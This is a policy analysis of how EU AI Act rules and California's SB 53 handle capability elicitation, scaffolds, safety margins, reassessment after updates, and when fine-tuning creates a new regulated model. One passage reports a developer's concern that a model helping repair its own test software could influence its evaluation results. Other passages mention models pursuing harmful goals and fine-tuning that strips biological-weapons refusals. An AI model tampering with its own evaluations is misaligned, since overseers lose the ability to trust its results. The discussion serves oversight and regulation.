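The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compares what eight companies published with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. The models date from 2025. Three of the companies reported methods of elicitation:

| Company and model | Attempts and budgets | Scaffolds and tools | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in hacking tests; five attempts at long virology tasks | A scaffold that summarises earlier work; a code editor and command line | Prompts revised after failures; a version without safety training |
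| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts at hacking exercises; several runs on AI research tests | Tools in hacking tests; scaffolds where relevant | Extra training, including versions without safety training |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests; 50 in tests for deception | Scaffolds that let the model reflect on its work; tools in hacking tests | Open-ended prompting over several turns |

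For AI research tasks, Google DeepMind used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total either way. OpenAI did not specify which evaluations used extra training, scaffolds or special prompts. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned", though they may have done work they did not publish.

Even the fuller reports are hard to compare. Equally capable models could get different scores if one company allows 12 attempts and another allows 50, and a list of techniques does not show how much effort went into each. METR's example framework includes better questions for developers, such as whether they spent at least a week of one person's time on eliciting complex agentic abilities, and whether an outsider with a simple scaffold could get close to their best results.

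Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes tests of several snapshots of the model from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic used the highest score that any snapshot achieved. This is cautious, since there may be no single version available to users that is best at everything.

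On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at low effort and 65.4% at maximum effort in the Terminus-2 scaffold. Anthropic also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex in Terminus-2, where it scored 57.5%. It scored 64.7% in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, so a developer that tests a rival's model in an unfamiliar scaffold may underestimate it.

Models sometimes perform better below maximum effort. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a correction saying that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at high rather than maximum effort. An assessor who uses the maximum for every setting can therefore miss a model's best performance.

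Anthropic gave no numerical margin for later scaffolds when it explained its decision to release Opus 4.6. To assess automated AI research, it surveyed 16 employees, and none thought the model could replace an entry-level remote researcher or engineer with "current or near-future elicitation and scaffolding". The survey covered agents that did not exist yet, so it partly served the purpose of a margin. But the result depends on what a small group of employees expected, and outsiders cannot reproduce it.

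Companies may state their margins privately. Under the Code, those details go in the report to the AI Office. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### A model that better scaffolding might bring near a threshold

Anthropic had already faced the problem of future scaffolds with its previous Opus model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its safety policy set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model's *System Card* (November 2025) concluded that it was below this threshold. None of 18 employees who used the model heavily thought it could do the job, and Anthropic expected it to lack the judgement and coherence for several weeks of independent work.

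The card then called it plausible that a model in a very good scaffold "may not be very far away" from the threshold. Pistillo quoted this in December 2025 as one reason the law on internal use of AI models matters. A company's own researchers are among the people most likely to build such a scaffold, and they can do it before the public sees the model.

By February 2026, the Opus 4.6 card put it more strongly, saying that such models "may be close". Some surveyed employees thought this was already true of Opus 4.6 with powerful enough scaffolding and tools. Anthropic also found that an experimental scaffold more than doubled the performance of the standard one on an automated test of AI research skills. A single test is weak evidence of whether a model can do a researcher's whole job, but it shows that the standard scaffold greatly understated what the model could do on that test.

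Anthropic made the exact answer less important. If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the company's policy would require Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write reports to that standard for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. The threshold also required a certain level of security, which was already in place.

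This works like an unquantified safety margin. The developer applies the next tier's safeguards before it is sure the model has reached that tier. The approach is sensible when the extra safeguard is a report, but it would be harder to adopt if the next tier required the developer to keep the model off the market.

In later cards, Anthropic placed new models below its threshold for automated AI research. It reached that conclusion for Claude Sonnet 5 in June because the model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research but "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers.

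These findings do not fully settle whether the earlier remark was right. A comparison with Mythos 5 is only as reliable as the elicitation of Mythos 5, since assessors who missed an ability in one model may have missed it in the other. The policy had also changed in the meantime. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that since February 2026 Anthropic has put less weight on whether a model passes a fixed threshold and more on overall assessments of risk.

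An overall assessment can still account for uncertainty. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A safety margin should produce this kind of adjustment, but without a stated margin it is hard to tell how much uncertainty would change the rating.

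### Where does "reasonably foreseeable" end?

Almost any agent can seem foreseeable after an accident, so a regulator might then read "foreseeable" more broadly than the developer did before release.

Appendix 3.2 narrows the dispute by referring to integrations that the developer plans or knows about. Common programming tools clearly qualify, and one bank's private payment system probably does not, although a developer should expect some customers to let agents make payments. The developer must also record its assumptions before release, so a regulator can judge them without relying only on hindsight.

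The reference to what the developer knows gives companies a reason not to look at how people use similar models, because those that never look will know of fewer integrations. The Code partly counters this by requiring developers to monitor their models after release. Its examples include watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use.

A margin added to test scores can allow for an agent that gets better at tasks the assessor has already tried, but a tool that lets it take a new kind of action calls for a new test. Before researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment in 2023, an assessor might have tested its chemistry skills only through written questions. Adding a percentage to the written test score would not have predicted what the model could do with a robot.

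### Would a margin catch every model?

If an assessor assumes a large enough gain, every model exceeds every threshold. Davidson and colleagues estimated some compute-equivalent gains so large that a developer that multiplied its test results by them would have to treat a modest chatbot as a serious danger.

The AI Act, however, determines which models the chapter covers, through training compute or designation by the Commission, so a smaller margin in the Code would not narrow the chapter's scope. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed the compute threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or let providers contest the classification quickly.

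An excessive margin could still push every model already covered into the highest tier. Developers would then pay for unnecessary safeguards, and the tiers would no longer distinguish dangerous models from safer ones. The Code limits this by allowing lighter treatment for a model that scores no higher than one already judged safe, provided nothing else about it would materially increase the risk. METR (2024) also tried to avoid being "overly conservative" in the evaluation protocol it published alongside its elicitation guidelines.

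The margin should therefore come from measured gains on the same kind of task. AISI's results could justify a large margin for hacking if the developer tested with few tokens, but not for medical questions, where using far more tokens brought almost no improvement.

### Can assessors match all later users?

Assessors have weeks to test a model, but users can experiment for as long as it is available. In its *autonomy evals guide*, METR hopes that a small, experienced team could complete its level of elicitation within a month, though it acknowledges that the work is labour-intensive. The attacker described in the Code's security rules has several months and up to €1 million. At AISI's average price of about $10 for a long hacking run, €1 million would pay for roughly 100,000 attempts, compared with the 10 to 50 that Google DeepMind reported.

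Assessors have some advantages over users. They can use versions without safety training, inspect the model's raw outputs and fine-tune weights that most users never see. METR's method also lets them count an easily fixable failure as a success, so they don't have to search for a fix that thousands of users might find. Most users also aren't trying to raise a model's score on dangerous tasks, though they do publish scaffolds that others can use for that purpose.

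More testing effort doesn't help once a test is too easy. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, with 30 attempts at each task, and Anthropic concluded that its current hacking evaluations could no longer track progress. A margin means little when the model already scores close to 100%, so the assessor needs to use harder tasks or rely on expert judgement.

Time pressure makes it harder to test for future configurations. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software used to test it, and acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use such access to influence its own results. The company found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 and did not consider the risk significant in this case. But if assessors let models do more of the testing because they cannot otherwise keep up, they also need a way to check the tests.

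The consequences of underestimating a model depend on how the developer releases it. If users get much more out of a model offered through an API than the assessors expected, the developer can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights cannot take them back, so it needs a wider safety margin and more thorough fine-tuning tests before release, such as those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

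## When must a developer reassess a model it has changed itself?

A developer that offers its model through an API can keep changing it after release, with more training, a new scaffold or a larger inference budget. Under the European Commission's guidelines, these changes do not legally create a new model, however large they are, but the developer must reassess the model when its earlier reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. California requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" frontier model, but largely leaves developers to decide what that means.

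### The lifecycle rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities from a large amount of data. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do, is part of the same lifecycle, even after release. The Commission chose this broad approach because developers reuse so much earlier work that it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. For example, they may merge the weights of several models or store the weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run.

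According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. This test does not apply to the original provider, which can exceed that share and still have the same model.

The Commission had considered a compute test for original providers too. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working draft from April 2025, distinguished "distinct models" from "model versions". Under the draft, another large pre-training run always produced a distinct model. For the systemic-risk duties, so did a modification that significantly changed the systemic risk, and the AI Office presumed such a change if the modification used more than roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. That figure is a third of the Act's 10^25 threshold,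 regardless of how much compute was used to train the original model.

Because the limit was a fixed amount, it would have covered small updates to large models. If a developer trained a model with 10^26 operations and then used another 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the AI Office would have presumed the result to be a distinct model, although the update added only 4% to the training compute. Under the final guidelines it is the same model, even if the reinforcement learning used as much compute as the pre-training. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two documents, notes that fine-tuning for a specialised use also stays within the lifecycle.

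The change removed a clear point at which the developer of a heavily updated model had to start again. Under the draft, each distinct model needed its own documentation, training data summary and risk assessment. Now the developer must keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously, including after release, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. The developer has more discretion over when to repeat the expensive parts of the assessment.

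Compute is a poor test for deciding when a developer must reassess a model it has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm blog post, describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly changed what public-weight models could do, using far less than a third of the original compute. The post advises providers to consider whether a significant change has produced a new model, but the guidelines give little support for treating a model as new when its original provider made the change.

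Models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act. Under the broad rule, a provider could argue that a much stronger version released in 2026 is still the same model and keeps the later deadline. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that blur the boundaries between models, but they don't settle whether a small model with its own pre-training run shares the lifecycle of the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, though the Commission will follow its guidelines when it enforces the Act.

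### Updates that change a model's legal status

A provider must keep counting training compute throughout a model's lifecycle. If a model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, and the provider later plans a round of reinforcement learning that will use 2 × 10^24 more, the total will be 1.1 × 10^25. The provider must then notify the Commission, possibly before the new training starts.

A scaffold adds nothing to that count, but it might still affect a model's status. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue to the Commission that the model presents no systemic risk, and the Commission advises it to include information such as the model's expected tool use. If the Commission agrees and the facts behind its decision later change substantially, the provider must notify it again. A provider that succeeded partly because its model was expected to have few tools might therefore have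 to notify the Commission again after adding more.

### What reopens an assessment under the Code

The Code of Practice sets out when to reassess models with systemic risk. A developer that does not follow the Code must show compliance in some other way. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines since August 2, 2026.

Measure 1.2 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, provides for two levels of assessment. Developers run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, throughout the model's lifecycle at trigger points that they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or "affordances", which include the model's access to tools. For example, a developer might run a set of hacking tests whenever it doubles the token limit. If the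 results are worrying, it broadens the assessment or begins a full one.

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must carry out a full assessment before releasing the model and again whenever Measure 7.6 requires an update to its Model Report, the document that explains its decision to the AI Office.

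An update is due when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Measure 7.6 gives these examples:

- The model's abilities, behaviour or access to resources have changed materially, or soon will, for instance because of "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute".
- There has been, or will be, a material change in the model's "use and/or integrations into AI systems".
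- A condition has arisen that the developer had listed in its report as one that would end the justification.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

The example about integrations covers changes the developer did not make. If thousands of companies begin connecting a model to payment systems, its developer may have to reassess the model without having changed it.

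The Code does not define "materially", and it is unclear how these examples fit with safety margins. Suppose a developer found that its model could do three-hour hacking tasks, but designed its safeguards for nine-hour tasks to allow for stronger agents. A new scaffold then lets the model do six-hour tasks. In the ordinary sense of the word, its capabilities have changed materially, and such a change is one of the listed grounds for an update. Yet the original justification allowed for the gain, so it arguably still holds. Requiring an update would give the AI Office more information, while not requiring one would reward developers for setting a generous margin. The difference may be small in practice, because developers need not repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

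A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update must finish the full assessment before the change reaches the market. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. It must also update the report every six months for its most capable models. This regular update is not required if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances are unchanged, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model qualifies for lighter treatment.

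### The route for "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer can get that lighter treatment by comparing a model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have passed a full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's Safety and Security Chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

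For each risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-related ability, apart from increases too small to matter.
- The developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

Although the lifecycle rule treats successive updates as one model, under the Code this comparison is between individual versions, so a developer can compare this month's version with the one it assessed in the spring. If the new version qualifies for a given risk, the developer can skip the external evaluation of that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report.

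This works well for a cheaper version or a bug fix, but badly for an upgrade meant to score higher. The result also depends on how the developer runs the benchmarks. A new scaffold will not change the score if the developer tests both versions in the old one. The third condition helps only if the developer already knows about the difference. If the reference later loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

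### California's "substantially modified" models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a transparency report for a new frontier model and for a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The National Law Review lists this among the duties already in effect.

The statute does not define what counts as a substantial modification. It requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is big enough to require a new report. They must follow those frameworks, so a precise rule would bind the company that wrote it. But the company can change the rule if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they do not have to publish a rule for identifying them.

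A new transparency report does not necessarily require new tests. Large developers must summarise the risk assessments they conducted under their frameworks, so the framework determines how much they reassess. Updates that only the company's staff can use do not require a transparency report, because "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. The developer's regular summaries to the state about internal use may cover these updates instead.

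It is also unclear whether a scaffold can modify a model. SB 53 defines an AI model as a kind of system, which suggests that it can. However, a model becomes a frontier model through its training compute, and the statute's examples of "material modifications" are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An older California law on training data, summarised at the start of the bill, covers substantial modifications of a "system or service". Legislators could have used that wording in SB 53 but did not, so it seems more likely that a scaffold cannot modify a model.

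### Company frameworks

Both regimes thus rely heavily on rules that developers write for themselves. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model improved on automated tests by as much as would be expected from at least four times more "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more operations. It also called for one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out the model's capabilities. The time limit was crude, but it could catch gains from scaffolds that a count of training compute would miss. Anthropic has put less weight on fixed thresholds since February 2026.

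OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relied on judgement instead of numbers to decide when a model needed reassessment. It covered agent systems that substantially advanced the capability frontier, significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, and minor updates that brought unexpectedly large gains.

### Three updates compared

A hypothetical developer follows the Code and sells a coding agent in the EU and California. The underlying model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The developer plans to use a new scaffold without changing the weights, raise the token limit from 5 million to 50 million, and run a round of reinforcement learning that takes 10^25 operations.

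| Update | EU draft, April 2025 | Final EU guidelines | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scaffold | Same model | Same model | Reassess if it materially undermines the justification; new tools are a listed example | Probably no new report, unless the developer's framework counts scaffolds |
| Tenfold inference budget | Same model | Same model | Same test; more inference compute is a listed example | Probably no new report, unless the framework counts it |
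| Reinforcement learning | Presumed a distinct model | Same model | Same test; further post-training is a listed example | New report if the change meets the developer's own standard |

The developer cannot tell whether the scaffold matters without testing it. The choice of scaffold made a large difference for Claude Opus 5 on hard command-line tasks, but almost none in METR's tests of an earlier Opus model. The lighter evaluations in Measure 1.2 suit this situation. The deadline is less clear, because the duty to finish before release applies to a "deliberate change to a model", and a scaffold is outside the weights. The Code treats versions with different tools as versions of the same model, so a scaffold that adds a tool probably counts as such a change. The Code is unclear on whether a scaffold that only handles errors better also counts.

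Whether the larger budget calls for reassessment depends largely on how many tokens the first assessment used. If the assessors already used 50 million, they may have measured everything the update adds. If they stopped at 5 million, AISI's results suggest that they should repeat the hacking tests but would probably learn little from repeating the medical ones. The Code is less clear about a developer that raises only the default budget. Users could already choose the higher setting, so the model's maximum capabilities are unchanged, but far more people will now use that setting. A large enough shift might count as a material change in "use".

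Under every regime, the case for a new assessment is strongest after reinforcement learning, because it changes the weights. But a short round that makes the agent more polite may not be a material change. A developer could also miss the effect of a major round by testing in the wrong scaffold. Training with Polar improved one model greatly in Codex but hardly at all in Qwen Code, so a developer that tested only in Qwen Code might have concluded that almost nothing had changed.

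Small updates can also add up. If three updates each extended the tasks that the agent could complete by 20%, none might seem material alone, but together they would extend those tasks by 73%. The Code's six-monthly reports help to catch this because each covers everything that has changed since the last report. SB 53 does not specify whether a developer should compare a new version with the previous release or with the last version it reported on.

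### Who notices a silent change?

Anyone can compare two sets of public weights, but a customer who uses a model through an API cannot see whether the developer has changed it. When Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026, users noticed before Anthropic's evaluations reproduced the problem. Users are well placed to notice when an agent gets worse at their everyday tasks, but they are much less likely to notice that it has become better at designing cyberattacks, because few of them ask it to design one.

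The Code makes developers partly responsible for finding such changes. They must monitor models after release, including inside their own products, so a developer like Anthropic could not monitor only its API. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions and to those with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Developers normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators could discover an unannounced improvement by rerunning old tests, but the Code does not require them to rerun tests after each update.

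The AI Office receives the system prompt as part of the Model Report, so it can compare prompts in successive reports. But a new prompt does not by itself require a new report, so the Office might not see it for months.

Companies that build on a model depend on its documentation. The Code's Transparency Chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), calls for developers to update this documentation for new versions and keep the old copies for ten years. Developers normally have 14 days to answer a builder's request for further information. But the chapter sets no deadline for telling builders about an update, so the bank with a loan agent might first learn of an update when the agent's decisions change.

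In California, a developer's staff may be the only people who know that a major update reached customers without a report. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against covered employees who report violations to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

### The cost of reassessing every release

A full evaluation can take longer than the time between releases. If each of Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026 had started an evaluation lasting the Code's 20 business days, the second and third changes would each have shipped before the evaluation of the previous change had finished. Requiring a full evaluation before every release would also delay repairs. Users would have waited about a month for a fix to the bug that made the agent forget its reasoning.

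Automated tests are much cheaper. AISI's long hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. A large developer could afford that for every significant release. The expensive parts are staff time, expert judgement and external evaluation. Just finding outside evaluators can take weeks, since the Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days.

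Developers could therefore run automated tests on every significant release and save full assessments for updates that change the results or let the agent do something new. Regulators could reduce the delay further by approving some planned changes in advance. The Code allows automated tests but does not specify how large a change in the results should lead to a full assessment. If developers publish that threshold before they test an update, they will find it harder to dismiss an inconvenient result as immaterial.

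## When does someone else's change create a new regulated model?

Under the EU's guidelines, a company that retrains another developer's model can become the provider of a legally new model, whereas a developer that retrains its own still has the same model, however much it changes. Retraining by another company rarely creates a new model, because the European Commission's main test is whether the change used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning can make a model much more capable or remove its safeguards with a tiny fraction of that amount, and adding a scaffold uses no training compute.

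### The one-third rule

Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model can create a new one, but the Act does not specify how big the change must be. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said that a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission cites the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a major change to a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product.

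To give companies a figure they can check, the Commission added an "indicative criterion" that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a share instead of a fixed amount because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so using a third of the compute means training on about a third as much data. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would need to train on about 5 trillion to become a provider. A fixed limit would have been stricter for large models because training them takes more compute per token.

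For a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10^25. A modifier that cannot be expected to know the original figure, and cannot estimate it, uses a fallback threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of the Act's 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The model above is large enough for the Act to presume systemic risk, so the higher fallback would apply.

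| Change to the model | Compute used | Share of original | New provider if the original compute is known? | New provider if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scaffold, tools or system prompt | None | 0% | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 10^23 | 1% | No | No |
| Very large fine-tuning run | 6 × 10^24 | 10% | No | Yes |
| Continued training on a huge dataset | 2.4 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes | Yes |

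In the third row, the modifier becomes a provider only because the original developer kept its training compute secret. The gap between the fallback and the real threshold widens as training compute grows. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the fallback would be 100 times lower. A company planning a very large change therefore has good reason to estimate the original compute, and the Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. An estimate of 6 × 10^25 would be acceptable if the true figure were between 4.2 × 10^25 and 7.8 × 10^25, so the true threshold could be between 1.4 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^25.

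Ordinary fine-tuning falls so far below these figures that the uncertainty hardly matters. The European Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that few modifications may currently qualify. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and says it may change its approach as the technology and market develop.

### What a new provider must do

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it adds information about its changes to the existing technical documentation, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data cover only the data it used. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

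If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for such models. The guidelines do not spell out how the rule limiting a modifier's duties to the modification applies here, and that limit would be hard to apply. If fine-tuning teaches a model to find software flaws, the danger may come from combining that skill with planning abilities that the original developer trained, so an assessor would have to test the whole model.

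### Changes in instalments

The guidelines do not settle whether successive changes by one company count together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises modifiers to keep a running total, because the Commission emphasises responsibility over a model's whole lifecycle. Four rounds of fine-tuning with 6 × 10^24 operations each would take the modifier of the example model to 2.4 × 10^25, above the threshold. If each round counted separately, a company could avoid the rule by splitting up its work. A running total does not help when the changes come from different companies, because two unrelated firms could each add 30%, one after the other, without either using more than a third.

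It can also be unclear who made a change. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the developer normally keeps control of the weights, and the European Commission says this control may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If the developer counts as the modifier, the result is part of the original model's lifecycle, however much compute the customer paid for. The developer's continuing duty to assess risks would then extend to versions that its customers designed.

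### Could a scaffold count as a "significant change"?

Since a scaffold never reaches the compute threshold, its maker could become a model provider only through the general wording about significant change. The text gives some support for this reading. The one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission wants a case-by-case assessment, and a footnote in the guidelines describes fine-tuning as "one way" of modifying a model. Technology's Legal Edge points out that the guidelines specify little about what counts as significant. A scaffold can also affect capability, as Claude Opus 5's uneven results on command-line tasks showed.

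There are better arguments against counting a scaffold (the tools and control software connected to a model) as a modification of the model than for it. The European Commission refers to companies that modify a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system", so it treats integration as separate from modification. A company that adds a scaffold is integrating the model, so it falls under the rules for AI systems. The duties of a model provider would also fit a scaffold badly, because providers must summarise their training data and adding a scaffold involves no new training data.

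The wording could more plausibly cover a change to the weights that takes little compute. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with systemic risk until it stops refusing requests about biological weapons. This is a modification in the ordinary sense, and it could significantly alter the systemic risk with far less than 1% of the original compute. The company could count as a provider under the guidelines, which treat using more than a third of the original compute only as an indication. But in a shorter Q&A, the European Commission treats that threshold as the whole test, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed it.

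Elsewhere, the guidelines allow a model below the usual compute threshold for general-purpose models to qualify as one if it is exceptionally general, but the part on modifiers states no similar exception. The question may not reach the Court of Justice for some time. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a news report on the FAQ, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough. The first borderline cases may therefore be resolved privately.

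### Who answers for smaller changes?

Almost all fine-tuning stays below the threshold, and in those cases neither the Act nor the guidelines name anyone responsible for the resulting model's compliance. Orrick infers that responsibility remains with the original provider, which did not make the change and may not know about it. The Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, so Orrick suggests that providers require customers by contract to report modifications, supply documentation, accept audits and cover any resulting fines.

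*The regulation of fine-tuning*, a December 2025 article by Hacker and Holweg, describes what could go wrong if only original providers had duties. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech from an internet forum. The organisation would not have to assess the risks, because it would not be a provider, and the original developer would not have to assess a change it did not make. The high-risk rules would not apply either, since a hateful chatbot is not a listed use. Hacker and Holweg conclude that some modifiers must become providers. However, the one-third rule leaves much of this gap open, because this kind of fine-tuning needs so little compute. The original developer should have considered foreseeable misuse before release, but nobody has a clear duty to test the hateful version.

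Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether a change introduces or amplifies risks. A regulator could then treat the hateful chatbot as substantially modified even though it took little compute to make. Companies would lose some certainty, since two firms could scan the same change and reach different conclusions. They also want the test to apply in EU product liability law, so that a company that becomes a new provider also counts as a new manufacturer and can be liable for defects. The Commission's guidelines do not cover liability.

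A company might also become a model's provider through branding. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company takes responsibility for a model by putting its own name on it, as already happens with high-risk systems. In their example, a firm becomes the model's provider if it calls its internal assistant "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it calls it "UnicornGPT". Orrick also thinks that releasing a modified model under one's own name may be enough. It is doubtful that changing only the name is enough, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name.

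### Measuring the change instead of its cost

Regulators could instead compare how the model behaves before and after the change. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) set out two ways to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The first compares capability profiles, which rate each model's level in four broad cognitive domains. Suppose the original model's levels are 3, 4, 2 and 5, and the modified model's are 3, 5, 2 and 6. The differences are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which add up to a distance of 2. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the regulator treats the modified model as new, or at least counts the result towards treating it as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum of the differences to the largest one, partly because successive changes in the same direction then accumulate. This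 would cover changes made in small steps, even by different companies, as long as assessors always compare the latest version with the original.

The second method compares the two models' answers to individual questions, using a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA). Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA corrects for the agreement one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

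CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For each multiple-choice question, the assessor multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions. The expected agreement is the chance that two independent models would both choose the right answer or both choose the same wrong one. A CAPA of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than between independent models, and −1 means complete disagreement.

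Suppose the original and modified models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and every question has four options. If their answers were independent, the probability that both are right would be 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), and the probability that both pick the same wrong option would be about 0.013 (0.2 × 0.2 / 3). Their expected agreement is the sum, 0.653. If they actually give the same answer to 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.71. If they give the same answer to only 70%, it is 0.13. Both models would score 80% on an ordinary benchmark in either case, so their scores would not show how much the answers had changed.

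This example treats every answer as certain, which is the fallback when an API does not provide the model's probabilities. When the formula does use probabilities, a model that always puts 80% on the right option and splits the rest evenly would score 0 against an identical copy of itself. A regulator would therefore need to know how the original scores against itself before deciding that a low score shows a real change.

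The two methods can give different results. A model might answer easy and moderate questions exactly as before but do far better on the hardest ones, which would change its capability profile much more than its CAPA score. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth, and because CAPA depends more on the choice of questions. They accept that a model that improved only at a few specific tasks would not count as new under the profile method.

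A four-domain profile has a serious weakness for assessing systemic risk. Fine-tuning that makes a model much better at one kind of cyberattack might barely affect the profile. Removing safeguards might not affect it at all, because this changes what the model will do rather than what it can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's propensities but leave the details to later work.

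Testing every modified model would be burdensome, so the study also considers proxies such as compute, cost, and the amount and variety of training data. Before relying on a proxy, researchers would have to test it by applying one kind of modification at different strengths to several models, measuring how the capability profiles changed, and checking whether the proxy predicted the changes. No single proxy is likely to work for every modification. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, can reduce a model's abilities, but the study does not consider compute a usable measure of it. Removing skills from a model is also much easier than adding them. The Commission's one-third rule is also a proxy, but the guidelines justify it by an "expectation" that such large changes will be significant, not by an experiment of this kind.

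Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either method because they regard that as a choice for policymakers. They also leave open how much components of the surrounding system should count. They say that prompts, scaffolds and tools do not directly modify the underlying model, and neither does a chatbot's memory, which only changes the model's input.

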